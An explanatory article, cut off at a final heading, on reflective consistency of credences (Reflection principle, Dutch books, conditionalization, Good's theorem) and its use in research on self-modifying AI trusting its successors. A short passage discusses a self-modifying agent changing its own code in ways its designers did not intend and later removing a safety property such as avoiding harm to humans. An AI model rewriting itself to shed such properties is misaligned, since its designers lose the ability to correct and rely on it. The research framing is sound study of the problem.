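# Reflective consistency of an agent's probabilities and what it means for self-modifying AI

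## Degrees of belief about one's own degrees of belief

Reflective consistency is agreement between an agent's probabilities and its beliefs about its own current and future probabilities. The term also covers the agent's approval of how it forms those probabilities. An agent is anything that holds beliefs and acts on them, whether a person or a computer program. Philosophers have studied reflective consistency since the 1980s as a question about rational belief. AI researchers took it up around 2012, because a program that can rewrite itself has to decide whether to trust the beliefs of the program it will become.

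### Credence and conditionalization

An agent's credence in a statement is its degree of belief in that statement, expressed as a probability from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Credences are coherent when they obey the probability axioms. For a finite list of possibilities, exactly one of which holds, this means that no possibility has a negative credence, the credences in the possibilities sum to 1, and the credence in any statement is the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true.

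The best-known argument for coherence uses bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of an agent with credence 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its negation. If the agent treats its credences as fair prices, it will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the statement is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one bet wins, so the agent has spent $105 to get back $100. Philosophers call a set of bets a Dutch book if the agent would accept each bet but is certain to lose money overall. Some Bayesians (people who model belief as probability) think losing money is the wrong kind of reason to change a belief, but most of them still accept coherence and defend it on other grounds.

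For an example, suppose that an agent is planning an outdoor party for Tuesday. On Monday evening a weather forecast will come out. On Monday morning the agent has these credences:

| | Rain on Tuesday | Dry on Tuesday | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast of rain | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Forecast of sun | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.00 |

The conditional probability of rain given a forecast of rain is the credence in both divided by the credence in the forecast, or 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9. Given a forecast of sun, it is 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.2. These conditional probabilities describe the agent's opinions on Monday morning. On Monday evening the agent conditionalizes, which means it replaces its old probability of rain with its old probability of rain given the evidence it has learned. If the forecast is for rain, the agent sets the second row to zero and multiplies the first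 row by 2.5, so that the numbers sum to 1 again. Within the first row, rain goes from 0.36 to 0.9 and dry weather from 0.04 to 0.1, so rain is still nine times as probable as dry weather.

### Probabilities of probabilities

The statement "tonight my probability for rain tomorrow will be 0.9" is true or false, and the agent can have a credence in it. If the agent is sure that it will see the forecast and conditionalize on it, the statement is true exactly when the forecast is for rain, so its probability is 0.40. Tonight's credence will be 0.2 with probability 0.60.

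Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, a paper from the 1980s that went online much later, addresses a worry about higher-order probabilities. A credence is a state of mind, and an agent has only one such state at a time, so it is unclear what a degree of certainty about a degree of certainty would measure. Pearl answers that assessing a probability is a procedure, and that getting the number p from it is an event like any other. This event is uncertain whenever the assessment depends on things the agent does not yet know. Gaifman (2016), in *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities*, formalizes a similar idea. For every event A and every interval of numbers, there is a further event that A's "true" probability lies in the interval. "True" can mean the objective chance, an expert's probability, or the probability someone will reach in a fuller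 state of knowledge. Stacking probabilities in this way does not by itself lead to paradoxes. Those arise in a language where a sentence can also refer to itself and to its own probability, as in "my credence in this sentence is below 0.5".

The second level makes no difference to a single bet. Pearl compares an ordinary coin with one that a crooked gambler minted in a basement. The agent gives probability 0.8 to the gambler's coin being fair, 0.1 to its landing heads 60% of the time and 0.1 to its landing heads 40% of the time. The credence in heads is 0.5 for both coins, so the agent should treat them alike when betting on one toss. But new evidence can change the credence for the gambler's coin. If the gambler confessed to biasing it, the credence would shift to 0.6 or 0.4, depending on the bias, and seeing a single head would raise the credence in heads on the next toss to 0.504.

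The right action can depend on whether a credence is likely to change, as well as on its current value. Pearl borrows a case from the statistician David Spiegelhalter, in which a patient at a specialist clinic has a 10% chance of gastric cancer because that is the rate among patients there. The specialist may be unwilling to decide anything before asking more questions. After asking them, she may reasonably order an endoscopy (an examination of the stomach with a camera) even if the chance is still 10%, because no further question is likely to change it. Pearl then imagines a patient who refuses to answer anything. The refusal removes the specialist's reason to wait, but it doesn't make the 10% any firmer, because she is as unsure as ever about what is wrong with the patient.

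We can use the party example to calculate how much waiting is worth. Suppose a tent costs $30 and rain without a tent does $100 of damage. If the agent has to choose on Monday morning, it rents the tent for $30, because going without has an expected cost of $48. If it waits for the forecast, there is a 0.40 chance that its credence in rain rises to 0.9, in which case it rents for $30, and a 0.60 chance that its credence falls to 0.2, in which case it goes without at an expected cost of $20. The average is 0.40 × 30 + 0.60 × 20 = $24. Waiting therefore saves $6, so the agent should pay up to $6 for the forecast. The weights in this sum are the agent's probabilities for its own later credences. If the agent leaves the decision to a caterer who will see the forecast, it has to do the same sum with the caterer's credences in place of its own.

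The philosopher Henry Kyburg thought the extra level was unnecessary. His *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013), also from the 1980s, argues that ordinary joint distributions can always replace probabilities about probabilities, which offer no conceptual or computational advantage. This seems right for the party, since the 0.40 came directly from the table. But *Probability as a Modal Operator* (Frisch and Haddawy, 2013) objects that Kyburg's replacement works only if the two levels are already related in a particular way, which they need not be. The table gives the agent's evening credences only if the agent will read the forecast and conditionalize. An agent that might misread it, or whose software might change during the afternoon, has to consider separately what the weather will be and what it will come to believe about the weather.

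### Three requirements under one name

People use "reflective consistency" and related phrases for at least three requirements: self-knowledge, agreement over time, and self-approval. An agent can meet one of these and fail another.

Self-knowledge is being right about one's present credences. In *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs*, Roush (2016) follows Frank Ramsey, who in the 1920s identified a degree of belief with a disposition to act. People are often wrong about how they are disposed to act, so self-knowledge is not trivial on this view, whereas it looks trivial if a credence is a feeling. Roush's main case is implicit bias. An employer may sincerely deny thinking less of minority applicants, yet choose between résumés that differ only in the racial association of the name. On Ramsey's view, the employer has a belief about the applicants and a false belief about that belief. Roush argues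 that this error need not make the employer irrational, although a long tradition holds that it does because it leaves the employer open to a Dutch book. On her account, the employer lacks knowledge of a fact, and with a suitable rule linking the two levels of belief can make such mistakes without accepting a sure loss.

An agent's credences agree over time when its present credences match its expected future ones. The weak version of this condition requires a match only on average. The party planner meets it because 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.48, which is the credence in rain on Monday morning. The strong version, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, requires a match in each case. For example, on the supposition that the later credence will be 0.9, the present credence must also be 0.9. Frisch and Haddawy note that the strong version implies the weak one and is justified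 only if the agent's changes of belief come from learning.

Self-approval means that the agent endorses the way it forms credences. AI researchers often mean this by "reflective consistency", though they apply it to whole decision systems. They call a system reflectively consistent if it can approve the construction of systems like itself.

In a faulty version of the party planner, a bug will overwrite the agent's credence in rain on Monday evening with a random number: 0.9 with probability 0.40 or 0.2 with probability 0.60, regardless of the forecast. The agent knows this on Monday morning. Its probabilities for its own later credences are the same as before. It still has self-knowledge, because it knows its present credence, and it passes the weak test of agreement over time, because that credence is the average of the future ones. But it has no reason to approve of the coming change, since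 its present credence in rain is 0.48 whichever number comes up. If it leaves the decision until the evening, it will rent the tent with probability 0.40, and with probability 0.60 it will go without at an expected cost of $48. That averages $40.80, against $30 for renting at once. Waiting therefore adds $10.80 to the expected cost, whereas without the bug it saved $6. The case-by-case test does detect the bug, because on the supposition that the later credence will be 0.9, the present credence in rain is still 0.48.

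Doubts about one's *present* credences are harder to express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* discusses a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism (a blocked blood vessel) when someone points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She knows how confident she is, but suspects that she should be less confident. The natural way to express this doubt is to say that the probability of an embolism, given that her credence in it is x, is less than x. However, if she is coherent and certain that her credence is x, conditioning on that fact changes nothing, so the conditional probability is x.

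Even a modest doubt runs into this problem. Suppose that the doctor's credence in an embolism is above 0.99 and that she knows it. She cannot coherently have a credence above 0.05 in "I am this confident and I am wrong", since her credence that there is no embolism would then be above 0.05 and her credence in an embolism below 0.95. She could be told to lower her credence until she approves of it, but it is unclear what reason she would have to do so if her coherent credences left no room for the doubt. The encyclopedia entry resists the conclusion that her doubt is irrational, and I think most readers would too, because a doctor in her state who felt no doubt at all would seem worse.

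### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent self-modifies when it edits its own code or builds a successor, which is either a later version of itself or a new agent that will pursue its goals. The sleepless doctor can go to bed or ask a colleague, while a program in her position could delete the routine it distrusts. The party planner would pay up to $6 to remove its bug, because it could then wait for the forecast at an expected cost of $24 instead of renting the tent at once for $30. An agent that can modify itself but lacks self-approval has a motive to change, perhaps in ways its designers did not intend.

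Demski, Hsia and Rapoport treat this as a problem for AI safety in *Understanding Trust* (2025). Building a system that starts with a desirable property, such as avoiding catastrophic harm to humans, is not enough if the system will later want to remove that property. They say that an agent at one moment trusts an agent at another moment if, given the opportunity, the first does not prefer to modify the second. This definition is relative to a set of possible modifications, so an agent may trust its later self only because no better modification is available. A property "tiles" when earlier versions of an agent trust later ones with respect to changes that could remove the property.

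To decide whether to trust a successor, an agent has to judge the successor's judgements. The party planner could do this by listing both of its possible evening credences and what it would do in each case. An agent can't make such a list for a successor much more intelligent than itself. MIRI's *New report* introduces a 2015 paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares point out that an agent able to predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent must therefore base its trust on more abstract reasoning, a requirement they call the Vingean principle. They say the usual model of a rational agent, which picks the action with the highest expected utility (the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability), does not meet this requirement.

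The philosophical literature largely grew from the Reflection principle, which van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, calls the field auto-epistemology. The work on self-modifying AI comes mostly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Demski and colleagues trace it to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on decision theory, which already used reflective consistency. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff then developed a theory of agents that approve of building similar agents, and refined it with others at a MIRI workshop in November 2012. Those agents relied on formal proofs about their successors, and researchers turned to probability later.

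## Why a present probability should equal the expected future one

Two formulas express the strong and weak versions of agreement over time. Let P₀ stand for the agent's credences now and P₁ for its credences at some later time. The strong version, which is van Fraassen's Reflection principle in its conditional form, is

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

for every value r to which the agent gives a positive probability. The weak version, or averaged form, is

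P₀(A) = Σ r × P₀(P₁(A) = r),

where the sum runs over the possible values of the later credence.

The averaged form follows from the conditional form by the law of total probability. If exactly one of a list of possibilities holds, we can find the credence in A by multiplying the credence in each possibility by the credence in A given that possibility, then adding the products. When the possibilities are the values that the later credence might take, this gives P₀(A) = Σ P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) × P₀(P₁(A) = r), and the conditional form lets us replace the first factor with r. The derivation assumes that the agent is sure to have some definite credence in A later. The averaged form doesn't imply the conditional form, since the party planner with the random-number bug satisfied the averaged form for rain but failed the conditional one.

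### Agents that expect to conditionalize

Suppose that an agent has credence 0.2 that a patient has an infection and is waiting for a test result. The test comes out positive for 90% of infected patients and for 20% of healthy ones, so the agent's credences are:

| | Infected | Healthy | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive result | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Negative result | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
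| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

If the agent conditionalizes, a positive result will raise its credence in infection to 0.18 / 0.34, or about 0.53, and a negative result will lower it to 0.02 / 0.66, or about 0.03. The expected later credence is 0.34 × 0.53 + 0.66 × 0.03 = 0.2, which equals its current credence. The agent knows the test will change its credence, but the more likely small fall exactly offsets the less likely large rise.

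This holds for any evidence that comes from a partition, which is a list of possible pieces of evidence E₁, E₂, …, Eₙ, exactly one of which is true. If the agent is certain that it will learn the true one and conditionalize on it, its later credence in A will be P₀(A | Eᵢ) with probability P₀(Eᵢ). Its expected later credence is therefore Σ P₀(A | Eᵢ) × P₀(Eᵢ), which equals P₀(A) by the law of total probability.

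The conditional form needs one more step, which Briggs (2009) spells out in *Distorted Reflection*, because different pieces of evidence can lead to the same later credence. Say the laboratory prints positive results on white or yellow paper at random. Supposing that its later credence will be 0.53, the agent can infer that the result is positive but not what color the paper is. Its credence in infection on this supposition is a weighted average of its credences given a white positive and given a yellow one. Both are 0.53, so the average is too. In general, the credence on the supposition that the later credence will be r is a weighted average over all the evidence that leads to r, and this average is r because every credence in it is r.

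In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) found it odd that critics had not long before raised their objections to Reflection against conditionalization, which was already the standard Bayesian rule for learning. But Briggs cites the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg, who showed that van Fraassen's derivation of Reflection from conditionalization confuses the opinions an agent might actually reach with those it thinks it might reach. An agent that will in fact conditionalize, but doubts that it will, can violate Reflection even though it learns correctly. The proof therefore has to assume that the agent is certain about its own learning rule, and Briggs makes this an explicit condition.

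### Reflection is not an order to copy one's future self

Reflection relates an agent's present opinions to one another. One of these is P₀(A | P₁(A) = r), its present opinion about A on the supposition that its later credence will be r. We can therefore check whether the agent satisfies the principle without waiting for the later credence. Reflection doesn't require the agent to believe today whatever it will believe tomorrow. The agent waiting for the test couldn't do that, because it doesn't know whether its later credence will be 0.53 or 0.03. If the result is positive, its earlier credence of 0.2 was still not a mistake.

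An agent's present credence has to match its later credence only if the agent is certain what the later one will be. Even then, Reflection does not specify how to fix a mismatch. An agent with credence 0.6 in A that is sure it will soon have credence 0.5 could lower its present credence. It could also reconsider why it expects the change, and perhaps prevent it.

Reflection also does not bind the later agent to its earlier opinions. Troffaes and Goldstein (2013), in *A Note on the Temporal Sure Preference Principle*, find any such rule unconvincing, because nobody knows what they will learn or how further thought will change their minds. They think it is often reasonable for later judgements to influence earlier ones, because the later judgements will take account of everything the agent has learned and thought in the meantime.

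An agent can also satisfy Reflection while expecting its later credence to be somewhat off. Suppose it thinks that if its later credence in A is 0.6, the right figure is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7. Then its present credence in A, given that later credence, is the average of the two figures, 0.6. Van Fraassen allows for over- and underconfidence in this way, as long as the expected errors cancel out.

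### The Dutch book

Van Fraassen does not believe that rationality requires agents to conditionalize. He wanted a weaker condition that would still apply to agents that change their minds in other ways. In 1984 he argued for it with a Dutch book whose bets are made at different times.

In the simplest case, an agent has credence 0.6 in A today and is certain that its credence will be 0.5 tomorrow. Today it buys, for $0.60, a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. Tomorrow it sells the ticket back for $0.50. It loses $0.10 whether or not A is true, and could have foreseen this before the first trade. If its credence were going to rise, the bookmaker would buy the ticket from the agent today and sell it back tomorrow at the higher price. Weiss (2026), in *Redesigning Quantum Theory*, uses this argument in deriving probability theory from betting, and extends it to agents that are unsure of their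 later credences by adding a refund. The agent buys a ticket on A and gets its money back unless its later credence turns out to be r. The agent's price for this ticket is its conditional credence P₀(A | P₁(A) = r). If this price is higher than r, the agent is sure to lose money when its later credence is r, but not otherwise.

To guarantee a loss in every case, the bookmaker needs one more bet, on the later credence itself. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.4 to its later credence in A being 0.5. Conditional on that, its present credence in A is 0.6, which violates Reflection. The following bets use tickets that pay $100.

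1. Today, the agent pays $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if A is true. It will get the $60 back if its later credence is anything other than 0.5.
2. Today, it also pays $4 for a ticket that pays $10 if its later credence is 0.5. This is a fair price, because 0.4 × 10 = 4.
3. Later, if its credence is 0.5, it sells the bookmaker a ticket on A for $50, and will have to pay out $100 if A is true.

| Gain or loss in dollars | Later credence 0.5, A true | Later credence 0.5, A false | Later credence not 0.5 |
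| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet 1 | +40 | −60 | 0 |
| Bet 2 | +6 | +6 | −4 |
| Bet 3 | −50 | +50 | 0 |
| Total | −4 | −4 | −4 |

Bets 1 and 3 together lose $10 if the later credence is 0.5 and nothing otherwise. Bet 2 spreads that loss evenly over all cases. Briggs sets out the general version, in which n is the conditional credence, r is the later credence, and d is the probability of that later credence. The agent then loses d × (n − r) on a $1 ticket whatever happens. If n is smaller than r, the bookmaker takes the other side of every bet. Only an agent with n = r is safe, so the conditional form holds for every r to which the agent gives a positive probability.

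The averaged form has a shorter Dutch book. Suppose the agent awaiting the test had a credence of 0.3 in infection today but still expected its later credence to average 0.2. The bookmaker sells it a $1 ticket on infection for $0.30. The agent also sells the bookmaker, for $0.20, a promise to pay a number of dollars equal to its credence after the test. Once the result is in, the agent sells the ticket for exactly what it owes on the promise. It has paid $0.30 and received $0.20, so it has lost $0.10 whatever the result.

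### Reflection without betting

By 1995 van Fraassen no longer thought Dutch books a good basis for the discussion, because they depend on what may be too simple a model of decision making. He argued instead from professional forecasting. He imagined a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news, but whose manual for updating the figure overnight leads to a figure below 20% by morning whatever the new data are. People who have to plan in the evening normally treat the evening forecast as the best available estimate of the morning one. The forecaster's own procedures guarantee that this estimate is too high, and a forecaster who takes the job seriously would want to revise them.

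The fault can also show up in the forecaster's record. Suppose a forecaster announces "rain" when the probability is above two thirds, and "some chance of rain" when it is between one third and two thirds. On a hundred evenings the forecaster announces "rain", and each time the forecaster's procedures guarantee that the announcement will change to "some chance of rain" the next morning. Whatever the weather, one set of announcements will look wrong. The morning announcements were too weak if it rains on more than two thirds of those days, and the evening announcements were too strong if it rains on fewer.

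Van Fraassen derives the General Reflection Principle from this. An agent's present opinion about A must lie within the range of opinions that, as far as it can now tell, it may hold at a given later time. In the test example, the present credence must be between 0.03 and 0.53. This requirement is weaker than the averaged form. A weighted average always lies within the range, but so does a credence of 0.4, which is not the right average here. But the range version also applies to vague opinions. For example, an agent might consider rain two to three times as likely as not, which puts its credence between 2/3 and 3/4 without fixing a single number to average.

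The range version becomes as strong as the conditional form if we apply it to the expected values of uncertain quantities as well as to credences. Van Fraassen considers a bet on A at the agent's later odds. The bet is worth nothing unless the later credence in A is r. If the later credence is r, the bet gains 1 − r when A is true and loses r when A is false. An agent with credence r that knows its own credence gives this bet an expected value of r × (1 − r) − (1 − r) × r = 0. The later expected value is therefore certain to be zero, whatever the later credence turns out to be. The range contains a single number, and the present expected value must be zero too:

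(1 − r) × P₀(A and P₁(A) = r) − r × P₀(not A and P₁(A) = r) = 0.

Rearranging gives P₀(A and P₁(A) = r) = r × P₀(P₁(A) = r), which is the conditional form multiplied by the probability that the later credence is r. The party planner with the bug fails this test. It now assigns a bet on rain at odds based on 0.9 an expected value of 0.40 × (0.48 − 0.9) = −0.168, although it is sure that the later expected value will be zero. Van Fraassen fixes in advance which statements and quantities the principle covers, because unrestricted talk about one's own opinions could lead to paradoxes.

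The statistician Michael Goldstein had reached essentially the same result in 1983, as van Fraassen acknowledges. In Goldstein's version, the present expected value of any quantity X equals the present expectation of its later expected value, or E₀(X) = E₀(E₁(X)). If X is 1 when A is true and 0 when A is false, the equation is the averaged form of Reflection. If the equation holds for all quantities, including bets on A at the agent's later odds, it is equivalent to the conditional form.

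Troffaes and Goldstein base the result on preferences. Under their temporal sure preference principle, an agent that is sure it will later prefer U to W, or be indifferent between them, should not strictly prefer W to U now. Suppose U is an uncertain quantity and W is a payment equal to the agent's later expected value for U. At the later time W is a fixed sum, and the agent is sure it will be indifferent between U and W. It should therefore be indifferent now, so U and W have the same present expected value.

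The same principle implies that, as judged now, the agent's later expected value of X has the lowest expected squared error of any estimate it could form from what it will know by then. Let X be 1 if the patient has the infection and 0 otherwise. Keeping the estimate at 0.2 gives an expected squared error of 0.16. Treating the test result as the truth, and so estimating 1 or 0, gives 0.18. Using the later credence, 0.53 or 0.03, gives about 0.104. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* presents a related theorem that an informed decision never has a lower expected utility than an uninformed one.

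### Which premises a critic can reject

The two main arguments for Reflection have almost no premises in common beyond the probability axioms.

| Premise | Argument from conditionalization | Dutch book | Can a critic reject it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's credences obey the probability axioms | Needed | Needed | Only by giving up coherence |
| It will have a definite later credence in A | Needed | Needed | Yes, but then Reflection has nothing to apply to |
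| It is certain that it will conditionalize | Needed | Not needed | Yes |
| Its evidence will be true and will come from a known partition | Needed | Not needed | Yes |
| It will not lose memories | Needed | Not needed | Yes |
| It will trade at its credences at both times | Not needed | Needed | Yes |
| A sure loss shows that something is wrong with its present credences | Not needed | Needed | Yes |

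Requiring the agent to be certain that it will conditionalize is demanding, because even a slight suspicion of a future lapse violates the premise. Requiring it to know the partition in advance is also demanding. Troffaes and Goldstein point out that experience rarely matches one item on a list the agent could have written beforehand, and that people often change their minds by rethinking old evidence.

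Even an agent that always conditionalizes can have an expected later credence that differs from its present one, if it might mistake its evidence. Suppose the agent in the test example will misread one negative result in ten as positive, whether or not the patient is infected, and will then conditionalize on a positive result. The chance that its credence rises to 0.53 is now 0.34 + 0.066 = 0.406, and its expected later credence is about 0.233 instead of 0.2. Its present credence in infection, given that its later credence will be 0.53, is only 0.182 / 0.406, or about 0.45. The agent could fix this by treating its evidence as "I read the result as positive", which is true even when it misreads the result. Its credence would then rise to 0.45 after it read a result as positive, and its expected later credence would again be 0.2.

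The derivation from conditionalization also fails when an agent loses memories. Halpern (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, describes an agent that tosses a coin and sees it land heads, but knows it will have forgotten the outcome in a year. Its credence in heads is 1 now and will be 0.5 then. Even the range version fails, because 0.5 is the only possible later credence.

An agent that loses track of time is a harder case. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put someone to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. Some philosophers hold that her credence in heads should be 1/2 beforehand and 1/3 whenever she wakes. That would violate even the range version, since she knows in advance that her credence will drop. Halpern attributes the problem to her not knowing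 the time, which means the evidence available to her at different times need not form a partition. He defends a different way of assigning probabilities, on which her credence stays at 1/2. Under this method, if an agent has perfect recall, its present credence is always a weighted average of its possible later ones, even without a clock. But the weights need not be the agent's probabilities of receiving each piece of evidence, so the result establishes the range version but not the full averaged form.

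Critics of the Dutch book have mostly attacked its assumption that the agent will accept the bets. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher argued that an agent would see the loss coming and decline the first one. Van Fraassen considers a related reply, using the story of a boy who values one block at three marbles today and knows that next year he will value one marble at three blocks. The boy sells three marbles for one block and buys them back a year later for nine blocks, which leaves him eight blocks poorer. Van Fraassen answers that if the boy says he will refuse to buy the marbles back, he is not sure after all that he will be indifferent to that exchange.

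This doesn't answer an agent that refuses the first trade, but refusing may not help it much. Suppose the agent with credence 0.6 in A will sell a ticket on A for $0.50 tomorrow whether or not it buys one today. At its current credence, the ticket is worth $0.60, so it expects to lose $0.10 on that sale. Buying a ticket today for $0.60 turns the expected loss into a certain one of the same size. Foreseeing the sale therefore gives the agent no reason to decline the purchase unless declining would also prevent the sale. The critics' reply works best when the bookmaker can buy back only the ticket it sold, because declining the purchase then does prevent the sale.

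The remaining premise, that a sure loss reveals a fault in the agent's present credences, looks weakest in the case of the forgetful coin tosser. She would pay $1 today for a ticket on heads, and she is sure that she will sell it for $0.50 in a year. This Dutch book guarantees her a loss, even though she saw the coin land heads and has every reason to be certain of it. Troffaes and Goldstein mention forgetting as one reason to treat their principle as suitable for some problems rather than as a universal condition of rationality. Briggs accepts the Dutch book argument for conditionalization but rejects the one for Reflection, arguing that the latter reveals an agent's doubts about its own future reasoning rather than incoherence.

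## Why an agent would keep its own way of updating

A program that doubts its future reasoning may be able to replace the code that will do the reasoning. Suppose the agent waiting for the infection test is offered a replacement updating rule before the result arrives. Its credence in A, the statement that the patient is infected, is 0.2, and it expects a positive result with probability 0.34. A positive result would raise its credence in A to about 0.53 if it conditionalizes, but to 0.9 under the replacement rule. A negative result would lower it to 0.03 under either rule.

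After the test, someone will offer the agent a $0.70 ticket that pays $1 if A is true. A successor that conditionalizes will refuse, because the ticket is worth at most $0.53 to it. The modified successor will buy the ticket after a positive result and believe that it has gained $0.20. The present agent gives probability 0.34 to a positive result and 0.18 to a positive result with an infection. It therefore expects the modified successor to pay 0.34 × $0.70 = $0.238 on average and collect $0.18. Because it expects the modification to lose about $0.06, it turns the modification down.

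A successor that updates too weakly also earns less. If the ticket costs $0.40, a successor that conditionalizes will buy it after a positive result, for an average gain of 0.18 − 0.34 × 0.40 = $0.044. A successor whose credence rose only to 0.3 would not buy the ticket and would miss this gain.

No other updating rule has a higher expected utility than conditionalization, judged by the agent's present probabilities. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out a proof by P. M. Brown. For each act, the agent multiplies the act's utility in each world where it would receive evidence E by that world's present probability, and adds up the results. Conditionalizing on E divides all these totals by the probability of E, which doesn't change their order. The act that looks best after conditionalizing is therefore the one with the highest total now. This holds for every piece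 of evidence, so no other rule does better overall. Another rule can tie, though. For example, a successor that moved to 0.6 instead of 0.53 would make the same choices at prices of $0.40 and $0.70.

### The value of free evidence

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a related theorem about whether to look at evidence before acting. If the evidence is free, the expected utility of deciding after seeing it is at least as high as that of deciding now. Let U(a | Eᵢ) be the expected utility of act a after conditionalizing on Eᵢ. The two options are then worth

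deciding now: the maximum over a of Σ P(Eᵢ) × U(a | Eᵢ)

deciding later: Σ P(Eᵢ) × the maximum over a of U(a | Eᵢ).

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes the first line as the maximum of an average and the second as the average of the maxima. Each term in the sum for the act that is best now is no larger than the matching term in the second line, so deciding later can't be worth less than deciding now. It is worth more unless a single act would be best after every result the agent thinks possible. With the ticket at $0.40, an agent that decides now refuses it and gets nothing, while waiting for the test is worth $0.044. At $0.70, the test is worth nothing because refusing is best whatever the result.

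Skyrms found a version of the theorem in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. Skyrms also spells out the proof's assumptions. Looking must not change what the agent is looking at, as lighting a match to check that it is dry would. The agent must also be certain that it will conditionalize and then choose the best act. For example, a prisoner whose captor is about to implant a worm that makes people conditionalize on the opposite of what they see has no reason to wait for evidence. Molinari (2023) notes in *Trust the Evidence* that the theorem also fails for agents whose credences are vague.

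### Accuracy instead of profit

An agent may want accurate credences even if it never bets on them. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved that conditionalization is also the best rule for this purpose, as judged by expected epistemic utility. Epistemic utility measures how good a state of belief is, in purely epistemic terms, in a given state of the world (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, 2011).

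The result depends on the choice of measure. A measure of accuracy is strictly proper if, in the words of *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023), "every probabilistic credence function expects itself to be most accurate". Squared error has this property. If an agent with credence p in A considers adopting q instead, the squared error it expects is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²,

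which is lowest when q = p. Absolute error lacks the property. Its expected value is p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × q, which keeps falling as q rises whenever p is above 0.5. After a positive result, an agent with credence 0.53 would expect an absolute error of 0.498 if it stayed there and 0.476 if it moved to 0.9. An agent that wanted to minimize absolute error would therefore welcome the replacement rule, and would like a jump to 1 even better.

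With a strictly proper measure, the proof is like Brown's. For each piece of evidence, the conditional credences have the best expected accuracy when the expectation is calculated using those same credences. Averaging these expectations, weighted by the probability of the evidence, shows that the agent currently expects conditionalization to be the most accurate rule. This time there are no ties, because any departure from conditionalization after evidence with positive probability makes the expected score worse. In the test example, the replacement rule raises the expected squared error from about 0.104 to 0.151.

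Squared error also corresponds to lost money. Suppose the ticket's price is random, with all amounts between $0 and $1 equally likely, and the successor buys whenever the price is below its credence q. If the right credence is p, the successor's expected gain falls short of the best possible by (q − p)² / 2, which is half the extra squared error. The replacement rule would therefore cost the agent 0.34 × (0.9 − 0.53)² / 2, or about $0.023, per ticket.

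### Expecting to gain from later judgements

Good's proof covers agents that learn by conditionalizing on something they could have described beforehand. Skyrms extends it to agents that have an experience they can't put into words, or that simply think for a while, as long as they satisfy Reflection for their later credences as a whole. The expected utility of each act is a linear function of the agent's credences, so the expected utility of the best available act is a convex function of them. Because Reflection ensures that the later credences average to the present ones, the expected utility of the best act will on average be at least as high as it is now, and higher if the best act might change. Reflection also ensures that the present agent, supposing that it will have particular later credences, values each act as it would if it already had them.

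Conversely, Huttegger (2014), in *Learning Experiences, Expected Inaccuracy, and the Value of Knowledge*, derives Reflection from the postulate that genuine learning can't lead an agent to make foreseeably worse decisions. To see why, suppose that an agent violates Reflection because its present credence in A, given that its later credence will be r, is n, which is lower than r. Now consider a ticket on A with a price between n and r that is void unless the later credence is r. The later agent will buy it, and the present agent expects the purchase to lose money. The modified successor is an example, with n = 0.53, r = 0.9 and a price of $0.70. If n is higher than r, the later agent will sell such a ticket for less than the present agent thinks it is worth.

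*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that this equivalence requires the later agent to know its own credences. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.5 to each of two possibilities, a and b. Its later credence in a will be 0.9 if a is true and 0.2 if b is true, but the later agent will not be sure which of these credences it has. In either case its credences will be closer to the truth than the present ones, so the present agent would leave any decision to it. But Reflection fails, because the present agent's credence in a, given that its later credence in a will be 0.9, is 1, not 0.9. Even the averaged form fails, since the expected later credence is 0.55, not 0.5.

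The equivalence also fails, as Dorst and colleagues point out, if the agent trusts the later judgement only on certain questions. For example, a perfect test might move a timid successor's credence in infection to 0.9 if the patient is infected and to 0.1 if not. For any bet on infection alone, the present agent does at least as well by leaving the decision to this successor as by betting now on its own credence of 0.2. Reflection still fails, because on the supposition that the later credence will be 0.9, the present agent is certain of infection rather than 90% confident. To exploit the failure, a bookmaker would need a more unusual bet, such as a ticket that pays $1 if the patient is healthy and is void unless the later credence is 0.9. The successor would pay up to $0.10 for this ticket, which can't win. An agent can therefore expect to gain from a successor's judgement and still want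 to change it. The present agent prefers the timid successor to deciding now, but it would rather modify the successor so that its credence moves all the way to 1 or 0.

Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, asks when a change in credences could result from learning. He proves that a set of possible later credences could come from conditionalizing on some partition, perhaps one the agent cannot describe, exactly when the present credences are a weighted average of the later ones. The replacement rule meets this condition if we consider only credences about infection. Credences of 0.9 and 0.03 average to the present 0.2 if the first has a weight of about 0.195, so they would be right for a better test that was positive about 19.5% of the time. The agent rejects the rule because its actual test is positive 34% of the time.

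### When an agent would accept a replacement

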